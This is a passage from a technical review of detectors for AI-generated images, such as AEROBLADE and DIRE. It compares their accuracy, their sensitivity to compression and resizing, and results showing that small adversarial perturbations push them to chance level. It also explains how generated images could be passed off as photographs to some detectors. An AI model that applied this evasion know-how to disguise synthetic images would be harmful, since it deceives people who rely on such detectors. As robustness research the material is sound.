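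Nguyen and colleagues describe NADD's 44.23% as a record for adversarial training as well as purification. It exceeds the scores of two older adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifiers that Räber and colleagues list, at 28% and 33% under PGD, but probably not those of the best current ones. ConvNeXt-B kept the right label on 85.8% of the images in Wang and colleagues' test. At that rate, it would match NADD if it labelled 52% of all clean images correctly, and one of the older ResNet-50s labels 62% correctly. This estimate is rough because Wang and colleagues' test used ten steps of PGD, which is a weaker attack than AutoAttack, and images that several classifiers get right, which are easier than average.

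Purification still has practical advantages, since it can protect an existing classifier without retraining and isn't tied to one type of attack. Athalye and colleagues note that adversarial training against ℓ∞ changes, by contrast, gives only limited protection against changes measured by other norms.

Compression did not help classifiers that were already robust. Räber and colleagues placed the high-realism version of CRDR in front of 11 top models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, and it lowered the accuracy of every one.

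## Can a generator's range tell its own images from photographs?

Detectors of adversarial examples flag images that are far from a generator's range. The same distance can also help distinguish the generator's own images from photographs. An image that the generator reconstructs almost exactly probably came from it, while a photograph usually lies outside the range and so has a larger reconstruction error.

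### AEROBLADE: one pass through an autoencoder

Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, proposed a test for images from latent diffusion models, which produce an image by decoding a short code. It needs no training and has four steps:

1. Encode the image x and decode the result, which gives a copy D(E(x)).
2. Measure the distance between x and the copy with LPIPS, which compares the values that the two images produce inside a trained classifier instead of comparing pixels.
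3. Repeat this with the autoencoders of other models and keep the smallest distance.
4. If that distance is below a threshold, report the image as generated.

Every image from a latent diffusion model lies in the range of its decoder D. That range has zero volume, so a photograph almost never lies exactly in it. Ricker and colleagues call this range a "constrained data manifold". The name is confusing because photographs lie on the data manifold but outside this range.

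A generated image still has some reconstruction error when the encoder doesn't find the right code, so AEROBLADE works only if this error is smaller than the error for photographs.

When reconstruction error is measured in pixels, a generator's own images often aren't reconstructed more accurately than photographs. Ricker and colleagues report average precision, which summarises a detector's precision over all thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 when half the images are generated. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, their detector AEROBLADE scored 0.957 when it measured error with LPIPS, a perceptual distance, but only 0.571 with mean squared error. One difficulty is that plain areas are easy to reconstruct in any image, so a simple photograph may have a smaller error than a detailed generated image.

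The test detects whether an image came from the decoder, even if the image shows a real scene. For example, a photograph passed through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder comes out in the decoder's range. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) found an unusual rise in the finest detail of such copies, which was still visible after JPEG compression at quality 60. When Ricker and colleagues had a model repaint part of a photograph, the repainted part showed up as a patch of low error.

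### DIRE: to noise and back

DIRE, short for diffusion reconstruction error, is an earlier method by Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*. It uses the diffusion process itself:

1. Run a deterministic sampler backwards to turn the image x into noise.
2. Run the sampler forwards from that noise to produce a new image x′.
3. Compute the absolute difference |x − x′| for every pixel value.
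4. Give this difference image to a classifier trained to separate photographs from generated images.

The diffusion model was ADM, which works directly on pixels, and the sampler took 20 steps in each direction.

The model's range alone cannot explain how DIRE tells generated images from photographs. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) describes DIRE as assuming that a generated image lies close to the model's "image manifold". But if the sampler is surjective, as Jiang and Haghtalab conclude for almost all deterministic ones, some starting noise produces each photograph too, and a perfect inversion would reproduce the photograph exactly. DIRE can work only because inversion is imperfect, and only if the errors affect photographs more than generated images.

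*Instability in Diffusion ODEs* (2025) suggests why a diffusion model might reconstruct photographs less accurately than its own images. Inversion returns slightly wrong noise, and the sampler magnifies the error wherever it stretches space. It stretches most where the model's density is low, because the density of an image is the density of its noise divided by the stretching factor.

The one-pixel generator G(z) = tanh(10z) from earlier shows the effect. At z = 0, which lies in the gap between the two classes, the output density is 0.04, and an error of 0.01 in the code changes the output by about 0.1. At z = 0.3, the density is about 3.9, and the same error changes the output by only about 0.001. Both outputs are in the range, but the same code error causes a reconstruction error about a hundred times larger for the less probable one.

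In Stable Diffusion 3.5, reconstruction errors rose with this kind of instability. The paper also proves, under strong assumptions, that instability becomes almost certain as the number of pixels grows. One of these assumptions is that the model concentrates on a fixed number of small regions. The paper does not compare photographs with generated images, so it supports this explanation of DIRE only indirectly.

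In a latent diffusion model, error can come from the decoder or the diffusion stage, and the two can be compared. Ricker and colleagues added steps of inversion and denoising to AEROBLADE. One or two steps out of 50 made almost no difference, and more steps made detection noticeably worse. The useful signal therefore came from the decoder, and the diffusion stage mostly added errors.

A third method, *LaRE²* (2024), encodes the image, adds noise once and measures the diffusion model's error in predicting that noise. A classifier then uses this error together with the image. This method avoids the full round trip, which takes more than two seconds per image, and is about eight times faster than DIRE.

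### Accuracy on unaltered images

Wang, Bao and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 99.9% on bedroom pictures from eight diffusion models, and blur or JPEG compression did not reduce it. Ricker and colleagues found that these results probably came from a mistake with file formats. The difference images of photographs were stored as JPEGs and those of generated images as PNGs, which lose no detail. When Ricker and colleagues converted the generated ones to JPEG at the same quality, accuracy fell from 100% to 50%. They then took difference images from generated pictures only, saved half as JPEGs and labelled that half "real". The classifiers separated the halves with at least 99.7% accuracy.

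*Fragile Reconstruction* later retrained DIRE. The detector was again nearly perfect on images from the generator used in training, but much worse on images from unfamiliar generators such as FLUX.

AEROBLADE detects generated images without a trained classifier. Ricker and colleagues tested it on 1,000 photographs and 1,000 images from each of seven generators. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it detected between 96.3% and 99.9% of the generated images. The table gives average precision for four of the generators, using the best-performing layer of LPIPS.

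| Autoencoder | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Kandinsky 2.1 | Midjourney 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 0.991 | 0.777 | 0.878 | 0.933 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.722 | 0.996 | 0.879 | 0.998 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 0.552 | 0.623 | 0.999 | 0.882 |
| Smallest error of the three | 0.978 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

If a detector doesn't have the model that made an image, the image is usually outside the ranges it can check, so the detector may mistake it for a photograph. A detector with only Kandinsky's autoencoder did little better than guessing on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Midjourney's autoencoder is not public, but its images were easy to detect with Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder, so the two autoencoders are probably similar. *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) lists this dependence on the reconstructing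 model and the computation needed to run a diffusion model as the two main limitations of such methods.

The range does not explain all of AEROBLADE's success either. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested a version with a single Stable Diffusion autoencoder on 800 photographs and 700 images from seven generators. The area under the ROC curve was 0.807 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose decoder is closely related to the one in the test, but 0.983 for GLIDE, which generates pixels without that decoder. Some generated images must be easy to reconstruct for other reasons, such as a lack of fine detail.

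### Compression and resizing

Zhou and Wang also found that results depended heavily on whether they resized the images. Resizing every image so that its shorter side was 512 pixels raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.528 to 0.911 for BigGAN, but lowered it from 0.989 to 0.834 for Midjourney. This is likely because enlarging BigGAN's small pictures makes them smooth and easy to reconstruct, while shrinking Midjourney's large ones moves them outside the decoder's range.

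Compression reduced detection more gradually. After Zhou and Wang saved all images in the same format, the area fell from 0.835 to 0.790 at JPEG quality 70 and 0.775 at quality 50. Without this step, one version of the score appeared to improve under compression, mainly because the photographs were already JPEG files and the generated images were not.

A related detector, DRCT, trains on diffusion reconstructions but does not measure reconstruction error. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that DRCT's accuracy fell from 73.4% at JPEG quality 100 to 64.7% at quality 30, and to 63.1% when images were shrunk to half size. The paper's own detector, CuRe, lost only about two points under the same compression, so detectors need not be this sensitive to compression.

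### Small adversarial changes

*Fragile Reconstruction* tested DIRE, LaRE² and AEROBLADE on images from ADM, Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX and VQDM. Each test set had 5,000 photographs and 5,000 generated images. Attackers with full knowledge of the detector reduced its accuracy to nearly zero using ℓ∞ perturbations of at most 8/255.

Attackers who knew neither the detection method nor the generator behind its training data reduced average accuracy to between 49.3% and 52.0%, depending on the pair of methods. Random noise with the same budget reduced accuracy much less. On FLUX images, DIRE kept about 85% accuracy and LaRE² about 75%.

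The detectors' accuracy was 50%, which is chance level here, because they tended to give the same answer for every image, not because they answered at random. A detector that always answers "real" lets every generated image pass, while one that always answers "generated" is equally useless but lets none pass. The paper found that AEROBLADE labels pure noise "real", while DIRE trained on ADM labels it "generated". If they label attacked images the same way, someone could pass off a generated image as a photograph to AEROBLADE but not to this version of DIRE.

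The paper attributes the fragility to a weak signal. DIRE's difference images are faint, and the attacks changed them by about 90% of their magnitude. With AEROBLADE, it is also easy to make a generated image pass as a photograph, because almost any change moves the image out of the decoder's range.

Two standard defences, diffusion purification and adversarial training, did not solve the problem. Purification left accuracy near 50% in most settings, and on unaltered images it reduced accuracy to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE. It passes photographs through a generator, which removes the difference the detectors use. With adversarial training, accuracy under attack was at most 3.4% for DIRE. For LaRE², it was 90.3% on FLUX but only 23% to 39% on the other three generators.

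Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, found similar weaknesses with smaller budgets. They altered 300 images from Midjourney, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 to test AEROBLADE, which two of the researchers had helped develop, and two refinements of it, HFI and RDD. Detection was generally no better than guessing at a budget of 3/255 or 4/255. Light JPEG compression after the attack helped the detectors slightly, but stronger compression did not.

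They also note that the autoencoders of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 generally leave smaller reconstruction errors than older ones. A detector that keeps the smallest error may therefore mistake a photograph for a generated image if a new autoencoder reconstructs it well. As decoders improve, their ranges come closer to photographs, and the difference that AEROBLADE relies on should shrink even without an attacker.

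### The claim that reconstruction adds resistance

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection*, had reached a more favourable conclusion about DIRE. They trained detectors on five sets of faces and attacked them with PGD. Ordinary classifiers applied directly to the images fell to 0% accuracy on every set. DIRE did much better, especially with adversarial training.

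| Faces | DIRE, no attack | DIRE, attacked | Attacked, with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (real) | 100.0% | 81.2% | 100.0% |
| LFW (real) | 100.0% | 97.7% | 100.0% |
| Selfie (real) | 99.9% | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| SFHQ (generated) | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| SDFace (generated) | 99.9% | 38.9% | 99.9% |

Sun and colleagues call this a white-box attack and say DIRE resists it because reconstruction denoises the image. But their published algorithm attacks the classifier as if it received the image directly, and applies reconstruction only afterwards. The attack therefore ignores the step that is supposed to protect the detector. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, the attacker with full knowledge targets the whole detector, including reconstruction. MagNet's accuracy had collapsed in the same way once an attack took its defence into account.

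Another result from Sun and colleagues suggests that their attack was too weak. When they adversarially trained DIRE on only LFW and SFHQ, its accuracy on Selfie rose from 25.6% without an attack to 40.5% with one. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so the strongest attack cannot raise accuracy.

The attackers' assumptions therefore probably explain most of the difference between nearly 0% and the figures in the table. They do not explain all of it, because attackers in *Fragile Reconstruction* who did not know the detector still reduced it to chance. But those attackers designed their changes against other reconstruction-based detectors, so the changes disrupted a signal that the methods share, whereas Sun and colleagues designed theirs against a classifier that takes the image itself as input.

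The images also differed, as faces vary less than the ImageNet pictures in *Fragile Reconstruction*. When Sun and colleagues tried DIRE on ImageNet-type images without adversarial training, the attack reduced its accuracy from 99.3% to 74.9%. They do not state their perturbation budget, so we cannot tell how much of the remaining difference is due to the budget's size. Attacking their face detector with reconstruction included, at a budget of 8/255, would separate these explanations.
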